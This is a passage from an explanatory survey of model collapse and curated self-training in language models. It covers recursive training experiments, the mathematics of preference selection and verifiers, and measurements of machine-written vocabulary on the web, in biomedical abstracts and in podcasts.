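The rapid loss occurred only with both sharing and repetition. Correcting the seeds afterwards did not fully reverse it, and 46% of the final model's texts still began with the phrase that had filled every text under the shared seed.

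Liu and Han found signs of a shared seed in data released by one peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so a shared seed may partly explain some published evidence of repetition. It probably does not explain the jackrabbit example, because beam search, which produced it, normally uses no random draws. With the seeds corrected, five of the eight models Liu and Han tested declined only slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations.

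### OLMo-2 trained on its own text

Most of these experiments used small models, so a more capable model might still learn from its own writing. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. Each model wrote one billion tokens, continued its pretraining on them, and then repeated the process twice. The researchers started each text with either an empty prompt or a prompt of three or 64 tokens from the model's original pretraining text.

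| Start of each generated text | 7B: average score | 13B: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Nothing, after three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Three tokens, after three rounds | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| 64 tokens, after three rounds | 59.0 | 63.6 |

The scores are averages over six benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge and reading comprehension. Neither model's average improved in any round. Perplexity on the original pretraining text ended higher in every case, rising from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to between 10.1 and 10.2 for the larger one. In one case, the larger model's perplexity fell to 9.3 after the first round before rising. The paper's summary of its results omits this drop.

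These declines are small, but the generated text was also a small addition to the models' earlier training. To rule out a bad training setup as the cause, Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models for one round on a billion tokens of OLMo-2's ordinary training text. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 with one collection of this text and to 66.3 with another. The second figure is hard to believe because the increase came largely from a 19-point jump on one benchmark. The larger model's average did not rise with either collection, although it ended higher than after a round of self-training. The controls therefore show that the generated text was worse than ordinary text, but not that the larger model could have gained much from another billion tokens of any text.

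Selecting texts by perplexity did not help. The researchers had the smaller model generate three times as much text as needed, then kept the most predictable third, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5. This kind of selection brings in no outside information, because the same model wrote and scored the texts.

GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with the original pretraining text and chose the original in 77% to 91% of the first-round comparisons. By the third round, it chose the original 98% of the time in two of the three conditions for the smaller model. Model judges have often favoured generated prose over human prose, so a strong result in favour of the original text deserves some weight.

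Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when other researchers report models improving themselves, the gains probably come from information that the model lacked and people added by writing the prompts, choosing the tasks or designing the quality checks. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't test such a pipeline against plain self-training. The inference is consistent with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved at mathematics by training on its own answers only because a program compared them with known solutions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reaches a similar conclusion in theory for text that a person or a better model has checked.

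### How much new human text is enough

New human writing can also supply outside information. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, worked out when it is enough, even if the developer cannot tell which texts people wrote. They treat a language model as a table of probabilities for the next token in a given context. At each generation *t*, a share α of the training text is new human text and the rest comes from the previous model. Let *n*<sub>t</sub> be the number of examples, *R*<sub>t</sub> the model's expected squared error, and *V* the error of a model trained on a single human example. Then

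$$R_t = \frac{V}{n_t} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)(1-\alpha_t)^2\, R_{t-1}$$

The first term is the sampling error from each new dataset, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, and the new human text reduces it.

With datasets of constant size, later models are never better than the first. If a fraction α of each dataset is new human text and the datasets are large, the error settles at 1/(1 − (1−α)²) times its original value. That is about 1.3 times when α is 50%, 5.3 times at 10% and 50 times at 1%. Without new human text, the error keeps growing until the model has lost all its variety.

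If the datasets keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed minimum, the error falls to zero and the models recover the true probabilities. This can happen even when the human share shrinks towards zero, if it shrinks slowly enough and the datasets grow quickly enough. For example, the human share can fall in proportion to 1/*t* while the dataset grows in proportion to *t*².

Keeping old text can limit the damage from training on generated text, but it cannot improve the model, however much text accumulates. Generated text contains nothing about human language that the earlier human text did not.

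The formulas also imply that removing generated text can increase a model's error, even if the detector is perfect. Suppose 10% of a fixed-size dataset is new human text and a perfect detector deletes the rest. The model then trains on a tenth as many examples, and its error is ten times the first model's, compared with 5.3 times if the developer had kept everything. The generated text helps because it carries information from earlier human text. A developer who still has that earlier text could avoid the extra error by training on it instead.

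Human language changes over time, and a real model applies what it learns in one context to others. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume instead that language stays fixed and that each context can be treated separately. People also write with a chatbot's help, which makes it harder to separate new human text from generated text, and their writing may repeat what the previous model already tended to produce.

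### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Shumailov and colleagues define two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail of the original text, and in late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. Other researchers use the word differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

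| What changes | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | It rises disastrously; it rises at all; or it grows without limit |
| The range of what models produce | Variety shrinks towards zero; whole categories disappear or blur together; rare items disappear; or output appears that the real data would never contain |
| The value of more data | Loss no longer falls with dataset size in the usual way |

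Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and others trained a series of models to generate faces and found that the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

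A single average can also hide which kind of damage has occurred. If each model in a series fits a bell curve to samples from the previous model's curve, the curve becomes narrower and its tails vanish. Its expected distance from the original also grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the centre of the curve drifting further and further away, not from the missing tails.

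*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against using any expected value to define collapse, because an expected loss averages over many hypothetical series of models, while a company trains only one. The paper instead defines collapse as the chance that a series ends up a certain distance from the truth approaching 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that because developers keep human text, collect more of it and filter it better, loss is unlikely to grow disastrously or without limit in practice. They still expect some rare items and categories to disappear, but cannot say how many or how quickly. This forecast is reasonable for pretraining, the stage they had in mind, but it offers less reassurance about supervised fine-tuning, where developers often discard the old examples and generate new ones with the latest model.

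### What perplexity and test loss miss about style

Losing rare words barely raises a model's average loss. Suppose 1,000 words each occur once per million words of human text, and a new model gives each of them a hundredth of its proper probability. Each occurrence adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss, but these words make up only 0.1% of the text, so the average rises by about 0.0046. Rounding to two decimal places could hide that increase, even though a reader of the model's own text would almost never see any of the 1,000 words.

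Over-used words are even harder to detect from the loss on human text. If a model over-used "delves" as much as ChatGPT did in Juzek and Ward's test, and spread the extra probability evenly over its text, each of the other words would become about 0.018% less likely, and the loss on human text would rise by about 0.0002.

Test loss also measures how well a model predicts human text, so it can miss problems in the text the model writes. A model can give reasonable probabilities to many ways of starting a story and still start most of its own stories the same way, particularly if a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Measuring the perplexity of the generated text can miss problems too, since a low score can mean either fluent prose or repetition.

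Measures of variety cover some of these gaps, but they can disagree. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, starting from a handful of classic English books. In samples of 13,000 words, the last model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, which suggests that variety had declined. Yet its most common words had become less dominant, and the chance that two words picked at random would be the same had fallen by almost half, which suggests that variety had improved.

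Short passages were especially misleading about variety. In 100-word stretches, the share of distinct words rose from 75% to 84%, but the vocabulary of the full samples, which were longer than 13,000 words, shrank by 43%. Training on human text could produce the same mixed pattern while the model's predictions improved, so Srivastava recommends reporting several measures of variety for texts of equal length, and a separate measure of quality.

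None of these numbers measures sentence structure. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) found that surface markers became more common during self-training while deeper syntax decayed. Studying such changes requires counting particular words and constructions in the human originals and in each generation's output, much as Juzek and Ward did for "delve". The OLMo-2 experiment would be a good place to start, because its original training text is public and its models are large enough to write ordinary prose.

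## Repeated training on text selected by preference

When a model trains on everything its predecessor wrote, rare words survive or disappear by chance. If people or a model judge select the text first, word frequencies shift consistently towards what the selectors prefer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when this selection is repeated, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, the user asks for an enlarged copy of one, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged copies. Text is selected in the same way when someone asks a chatbot for several drafts and posts the best, or when a developer samples sixteen answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

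### From one choice to the next model

Suppose the current model writes *K* candidates. Each text *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), which stands for how much the chooser likes it, and the chooser picks candidate *k* with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

With two candidates, a reward difference of 0.405 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the chooser picks the favoured text 60% of the time. The next model learns to write each text exactly as often as choosers picked it. If *p*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the model of generation *t* writes *x*, then

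$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

where the average is over *K* − 1 rival texts from the same model. The factor *K* is there because *x* could be any of the candidates. The rest of the fraction is always below 1, so no text can become more than *K* times as common in one round.

With very many candidates, the rivals' sum is close to *K* times the average of *e*<sup>r</sup>, and the text's own term in the denominator no longer matters. *K* then cancels:

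$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies a text's probability by the exponential of its reward *r*, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After *t* rounds, the factor is *e*<sup>tr</sup>. Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is the standard formula for preference training with the penalty weight β equal to 1/*t*. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one round of preference training with β at 0.1, even if nobody builds a reward model.

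The same rule gives the change in the average of any property *f* of the text, such as its length or its real quality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f] = \mathbb{E}_t[f] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(f,\,e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}$$

The covariance is positive when *f* tends to be higher in the texts that choosers like. If *f* is *e*<sup>r</sup>, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the average of *e*<sup>r</sup> rises until every text the model writes has the same reward. Each rise also reduces the differences in reward that made it possible, because the less popular texts become rarer. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variance of the reward falls to zero for any *K* of at least 2 if rewards have an upper limit.

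Texts that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If choosers were indifferent between stories about ferries and stories about foxes, selection would preserve both. But a reward can favour a subject even if it isn't defined by subject. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The proportions of the ten kinds of picture became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal. The paper has no experiments on text.

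### A tic word over ten rounds

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain the word "tapestry", and choosers favour those answers by 1.5 to 1. In the many-candidates limit, the odds that an answer contains the word start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds the odds are about 57.7 to 99, so 37% of answers contain the word. After twenty rounds, 97% do.

It makes no difference whether "tapestry" improves an answer, because the calculation depends only on how often people choose it. The number of candidates does matter:

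| Candidates per choice | Answers with the word after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 30% |
| Unlimited | 37% |

With two candidates, an answer containing a rare word is nearly always compared with one that lacks it. The answer with the word wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the word becomes only 20% more common per round.

A preference of 1.5 to 1 is much stronger than the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured among their raters. At 52.4%, ten rounds would take the word from 1% to only 2.6%, even with unlimited candidates. But one product can go through several rounds. A developer who picks rollouts for SFT and then picks the winners of preference pairs has selected twice before releasing anything.

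### Adding human text to each round

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if every round of training includes a fixed share of human text, the average reward still ends up higher than in the human text, but the model stays within a bounded distance of that text. Their guarantee holds when selected text makes up less than half of the training data if each choice is between two candidates, or less than a quarter if it is among four.

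Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derived where such a mixture settles in the many-candidates limit if tastes stay fixed. For the tic word, let *s* be the share of selected text, and suppose the human text uses "tapestry" in 1% of answers. The final rate *p* satisfies

$$p = 0.01\,(1-s) + s\,\frac{1.5\,p}{1+0.5\,p}$$

| Human share of training text | Final share of answers with the word |
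|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 33% | 8% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 10% | 70% |

The outcome changes quickly around a human share of one-third. While the word is rare, the selected text passes it on at 1.5*s* times its previous rate. If 1.5*s* is below 1, the word would die out without the human text, which keeps it at a rate only slightly higher than before. If 1.5*s* is above 1, the word spreads by itself. A preference of 3 to 1 would move the critical human share from one-third to two-thirds, so a developer cannot choose a safe share without knowing how strong the preference is. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when some of the choosers were malicious.

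The choice of human material also matters. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four kinds of picture at 8% or more of an image model's output while simulated users preferred aeroplanes. Adding an even mix of photographs failed for all four kinds, even though photographs made up half of the training data. A mix weighted towards the threatened kinds succeeded when photographs made up only a third of the data. A developer could weight human prose in the same way, but would already need to know which qualities the selection was removing.

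### Raters who disagree, and tastes that change

So far every chooser has had the same taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied two groups with different rewards. One group makes a fraction *q* of the choices and the other makes the rest:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

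If each group strongly prefers its own kind of text and gives the other kind little reward, the model settles on a mixture of the two, in proportions close to *q* and 1 − *q*. Repeated selection can therefore preserve both kinds of text, even without any human text in later rounds.

The mixture can still be far from how people write. Suppose half of the raters favour "tapestry" by 1.5 to 1 and the other half prefer answers without it by the same margin. By the formula, the share of answers containing the word slowly rises from 1% to 50%, because each half of the raters controls half of the choices. If only a third of the raters liked the word, it would disappear. The proof also assumes that text outside both groups' favourites becomes less common every round, so a style that everyone finds acceptable but is nobody's favourite disappears too.

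Tastes may also change with exposure. In Wei and colleagues' main model, users gradually come to prefer whatever they are shown, and a kind of text with a large enough early lead then becomes the only kind. They simulated this with an image model trained only on selected output. When the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When photographs made up 90% of the training data in each round, both runs stayed close to the original mix.

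For conspicuous words the drift may go the other way, as raters tire of them. This may already have happened with "delve" among Juzek and Ward's participants. Such fatigue would slow the spread of a word that raters have learned to notice. A model judge with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, and gives "tapestry" the same credit however many earlier texts used it.

### Filters that keep or flatten structure

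Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, replaces the neural network with a trigram model, which is simple enough to calculate exactly. It predicts each word from the two before it, using counts from a collection of text. If that pair of words does not occur in the collection, the model uses only the last word. In each generation, the model regenerates some or all of the collection, and the next model uses counts from the resulting text.

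Riis first tested repeated training without selection, using Project Gutenberg editions of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. When the model's output replaced all the training text in each generation, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived 12 generations, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences. When it replaced a quarter of the text, 83% to 86% of the vocabulary and 66% to 72% of the sequences survived. Losing sequences affects style more than losing words does. A model that has lost a particular pair of words continues from a single word instead, and because many other sentences share that word, the continuation is more generic.

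A filter was then added to the Doyle text to favour words after which the model could continue for at least five more steps without falling back. More of the three-word patterns remained usable, but the text became more repetitive. The filter favoured text that was easy to continue, which can be smooth prose but also clichés.

The paper's main theorem distinguishes two kinds of selection. Under a descriptive rule, writers may plan several words ahead, but they publish text that matches the statistics of the existing collection. The collection then loses every pattern too long for the short-memory model to reproduce, and planning ahead stops being useful. Under a normative rule, text must meet a standard, such as being a valid proof. If the standard requires long patterns, they can survive indefinitely.

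Riis illustrated this with an artificial language of five symbols, measuring how much of its five-symbol patterns a trigram model missed. After 40 generations this gap was practically zero under the descriptive rule, but under the normative rule it settled at 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64. The standard in this test was a fixed set of 30 five-symbol sequences drawn at random before the run, so the structure that lasted came from outside the loop, much as the known solutions did in DeepSeek's mathematics training. Riis expects tests and proof checkers to supply such a standard for code and mathematics, and warns that filters on open-ended prose may instead reinforce patterns that readers and editors already favour.

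A later model can inherit the filter's effects without applying the filter itself. Another of Riis's theorems shows that a model trained to predict the published text learns the filtered probabilities directly, if it can represent them. Removing a reward therefore does not change the text it has already selected, which fits what OpenAI found when it searched GPT-5.5's training data for mentions of goblins.

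### How good a verifier must be

An imperfect standard can be enough. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how imperfect, for a task in which each example has one of two labels. A model supplies the labels and gets a fraction *p* of them wrong. A verifier, which need not know the truth, keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The surviving data then contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − *p*)φ to *p*ψ. With unlimited data, the next model learns the true rule if the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, which requires

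$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Above this breakdown point, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Without selection, ψ equals φ and the breakdown point is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%. Only the ratio of ψ to φ matters, so a verifier can discard much of the good data and still raise the breakdown point, as long as it discards a larger share of the bad data.

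In the first experiment, the model had to find the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), a problem with exact answers. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidates, the best one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave that accuracy for only 19.2%.

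New models trained on ten million unselected answers did worse than the original. Selecting the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models matched the original when the verifier kept all the correct answers and roughly half of the wrong ones. By the formula, a generator that is wrong four times in five should need a verifier that keeps no more than a quarter of the wrong answers. The difference may arise because wrong numbers vary and partly cancel out, whereas with two labels there is only one possible wrong answer to each question.

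In the second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They trained new copies of Llama-2-7B on selections of the generated summaries. The copy trained on the eighth that shared the most words with the professional summaries beat a model trained on every professional summary. However, they measured success by the same word overlap, and they could select summaries this way only because every article already had a human summary.

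Without those summaries, Feng and colleagues tried selecting texts by how predictable each was to a model. Selecting with Llama-3 worked about as well as selecting at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 by the overlap measure. Selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better and led to an improvement on the original model. The researchers attribute this to Llama-2 favouring examples that were easy to learn and to the new information in the extra articles. The OLMo-2 models trained on their own writing had no new articles, and selecting by predictability did not help them.

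### A judge that knows one kind of text

Feng's verifier is equally likely to keep a good example whatever its topic. Many real filters compare new text with a reference collection, which may be narrow. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) had in mind a hospital or bank that can check generated data only against its own records. They proved that if a filter keeps the examples closest to such a collection, the variety of the data falls towards zero, even when the developer keeps all the old data, including the originals.

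This is compatible with the regression proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in which keeping the old data limited the error. The errors in that proof were random, so only the squared shifts, about 1/*t*² in round *t*, added up. A biased judge shifts the data in the same direction every round, so the shifts themselves, about 1/*t* each, add up, and their sum has no limit. If each selected batch had half the variance of the collection it joined, about 11% of the original variance would be left after 100 rounds.

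The tic word behaves similarly. If the developer keeps everything and adds an equal amount of selected text each round, "tapestry" reaches only 2.5% after ten rounds, compared with 37% when each batch replaces the last. It reaches about 7% after 100 rounds and never stops rising, so accumulation greatly delays the eventual outcome but doesn't change it.

Qiao and colleagues checked the result on four artificial distributions, with up to 500 samples per round. After 200 rounds of accumulation without selection, the spread of the data was 95% to 104% of its original value. With selection, it was 1% to 14%, and larger samples did not prevent the loss.

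The harm depended on what the images showed. Two of three standard selection methods did worse than random selection on a collection of ten very different kinds of object when their reference photographs were unrepresentative. All three beat random selection on portraits, which resemble one another. Combining reference information from ten owners, without sharing their photographs, improved results in both cases.

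The evidence on text is more limited. Qiao and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with a judge whose references came only from technology articles. The resulting models soon performed worse on other topics than models trained on randomly selected summaries, and they remained worse. Qiao and colleagues present this as a small test of the mechanism, but it suggests that a reasonable judge of technology writing can damage a model's writing on other topics when it is used to select text about them.

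### When selection improves prose

If the reward rises with real quality, the covariance in Ferbach's model is positive, so selection raises the average quality every round. The model only has to produce a better text occasionally, and the chooser has to recognise it, which is usually easier than writing one. R1-Zero improved at mathematics this way.

Repeated training on selected text can improve prose too. Even a judge like Claude 4 Sonnet, which agreed with screenwriters only somewhat more often than chance, would steadily improve a model's stories if its errors were random, because they would cancel out over thousands of choices and leave the effect of its correct judgments.

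The trouble is that a judge can be right about quality and also have a small preference for something irrelevant. Suppose half of a model's stories are coherent, and the judge favours these by 3 to 1. Separately, 1% of the stories contain "tapestry", which it favours by 1.5 to 1. In the many-candidates limit:

| Rounds | Coherent stories | Stories with the tic word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
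| 4 | 98.8% | 5% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 37% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first four rounds, but the tic word spreads mostly afterwards. By the end of round four, almost every story is coherent, so coherence no longer separates the candidates, and the irrelevant preference decides more of the choices. A developer who tested the stories at that point would see good results and have good reason to continue.

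The optimistic argument therefore depends on the reward still tracking quality among the texts the model writes now, after earlier rounds have removed the obvious failures. A program can still check an eigenvalue in round ten, but the assumption fails for prose because the differences between the remaining stories are finer and harder to judge. The judge's accuracy on the first batch is a poor guide to its accuracy on the tenth, and a developer can't calculate φ and ψ for the new batch without knowing which of the stories are good.

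Adding more judges does not help if they share the irrelevant preference, as the model judges of literature reviews may have done. Averaging their scores does not remove that preference, so repeated selection favors it just as it favors quality.

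## Machine wording on the web and in human speech since ChatGPT

A developer can replace its judges and filter its own training data, but it cannot control where people use a chatbot's answers. People post them on websites and edit them into papers, and web crawlers collect much of this text for later models. People may also start using words that chatbots use unusually often, even when speaking or writing without one.

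### How much of the web models write

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages. They took 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. The snapshots dated from January 2021 to July 2026. In the latest one, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine writing or editing. Many of the others were older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, the share was 35%.

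The 35% comes from a small part of the sample. Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of the pages in a snapshot have a date in their code, and that these are not a random subset of the web.

The detector, Open Pangram, scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated). The researchers flagged every page that scored at least 0.2, which can include pages that a person wrote and a model partly edited. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which are probably false alarms. On 62,370 pages, it agreed with the same company's commercial detector 96% of the time, but this figure is inflated because most pages are human and easy to agree on. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.61. The two figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The detectors show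 the same upward trend, but they can't establish who wrote a particular page.

Two other estimates used different samples. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive month by month and tested each page's longest paragraph. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl.

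| Study | Texts | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages published since ChatGPT, as of July 2026 | Significant machine writing or editing | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites new in a given month, early 2025 | Generated or machine-assisted | Up to about 35% |
| Graphite | Articles and list articles published in early 2026 | Mostly generated | 50% |

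Graphite's figure is probably higher because companies generate articles and lists to attract search traffic, while the other samples include many other kinds of page. The two 35% figures only weakly support each other, because one is the share among new sites in a single month and the other is the share among everything dated since November 2022, including the early months when machine text was rare. If both are right, the share among pages published in 2026 should be well above 35%. All three studies also relied at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so they may share the same errors.

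In Graphite's tests, its detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as machine-written, and on average each missed less than 2% of articles that recent models had written from summaries. Graphite did not test model-written drafts that a person had reworked.

By Graphite's count, the share of articles that were machine-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The agency suspects that publishers lost interest in generating articles because they do badly in search. In a separate study, it found that generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Common Crawl still collected them, so a model trained on its data can learn from pages that hardly anyone reads.

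Bestvater and colleagues also counted some of the models' habits in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These are uses per 10,000 words:

| | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 typical words and phrases, such as "delve" and "crucial" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The first column must rest on few pages, because it covers only the first months after the release. The later columns show that the words typical of machine text stopped spreading after early 2024, while em dashes doubled. Over the same period, the share of all .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Anyone tracking machine text by the 2024 word list alone would have missed that growth.

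Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web was becoming more uniform. Machine-written or machine-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone. They found no significant loss of stylistic variety (p = 0.17), although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that styles were becoming less varied. But their measure of style compared which three-character sequences occurred near the start of each page, so a word that models overuse would barely affect it.

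### Excess words in scientific abstracts

A detector has to learn from examples of machine text, and its results depend on which models and prompts produced them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided this by adapting a method from epidemiology. Researchers estimated the toll of COVID-19 by counting deaths above the expected number, without having to know what each person died of. Kobak and colleagues counted words in the same way, in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024:

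1. For each word and year, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once.
2. They extended the word's trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024 to get an expected share. If the word had been declining, they assumed that it would hold steady. They left out 2023 because models could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted the expected share from the actual one.
4. They took the words with an unusually large excess and separated style words, such as "intricate", from content words, such as "masks". They did this without seeing which year had produced each word.
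5. They counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a group of style words, and again subtracted the expected share.

In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" was 28 times as common as expected. There were 454 excess words that year, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak of the pandemic. Almost all the excess words from the pandemic were content words, while almost all those from 2024 were style words, mostly verbs. A new disease explains a sudden rise in "remdesivir", but it is hard to think of anything except language models that would explain hundreds of style words becoming more common at once.

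A group of 291 rarer style words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common ones gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, is a lower-bound estimate of the share of 2024 abstracts that a model had processed.

It is a minimum partly because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. It also misses the abstracts that would have contained one of the words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, corrected for the second problem. Let β be the share of texts that a model processed, *h* the share of human texts that contain a word, and *m* the share of processed texts that contain it. The share of all texts with the word is then

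$$f = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,m$$

Solving for β, and using the fact that *m* cannot be more than 1, gives

$$\beta = \frac{f-h}{m-h} \;\ge\; \frac{f-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; f-h$$

By December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of open-access papers, 17 percentage points more than the 33% predicted by its earlier trend. The extra abstracts can only come from the 67% that would not otherwise have contained the word. A model that added "these" to every abstract it edited would therefore have had to edit 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of all abstracts to produce the excess.

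Holzwarth and colleagues then used larger groups of words, so that nearly every processed text would contain at least one. This brings *m* close to 1, and they treat the highest result as an estimate of β instead of a minimum. The estimate is 31% for 2024 abstracts. For December 2025, it is 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers, which can count even if a model edited only one section. In passages of equal length, the estimate is 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods.

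The higher estimates are also more sensitive to changes in people's own vocabulary. Suppose a group of words would appear in 90% of abstracts without models, and now appears in 97%. The formula gives 0.07/0.10, or 70%. If people have started using the words more on their own, and the rate without models is now 93%, the answer should be 0.04/0.07, or 57%. A three-point rise in human usage would therefore add 13 points to the estimate, while a fall would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their projection of human usage becomes less certain with each year since 2022. They believe that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, and they point to a mid-2025 survey in which more than 70% of researchers said they used models to help them write.

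### "Delve" in podcasts

Word counts in papers can't separate a model's edits from the choices of a person who has picked up its vocabulary. Unscripted speech avoids this problem because nobody can paste text into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) initially found that words that language models use especially often were becoming more common in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. But academics often speak from notes, which a model may have written. The researchers therefore transcribed podcasts as well, and later extended the collection to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes (about 737,000 hours) in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier judged the speech to be spontaneous.

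To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other words. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, because the use of a synonym might fall as "delve" rises. They also excluded words that GPT models clearly over-use or under-use. From the rest, they chose the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar course to that of "delve" over the six years before the release, and weighted them to match it as closely as possible. If "delve" and this average moved together for six years and then separated, the gap is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. For the share of episodes containing "delve", the gaps were:

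| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Latest six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

They repeated the calculation for each of the 100 comparison words to see how often a gap like this arises by chance. In science and technology, none rose as far above its own synthetic control as "delve" did. The evidence for education and business is weaker, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

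The use of other words besides "delve" also changed. Of the 36 words that GPT models overuse most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly so. Two, including "underscore", clearly became less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier months as the release date, the average change for these words was close to zero.

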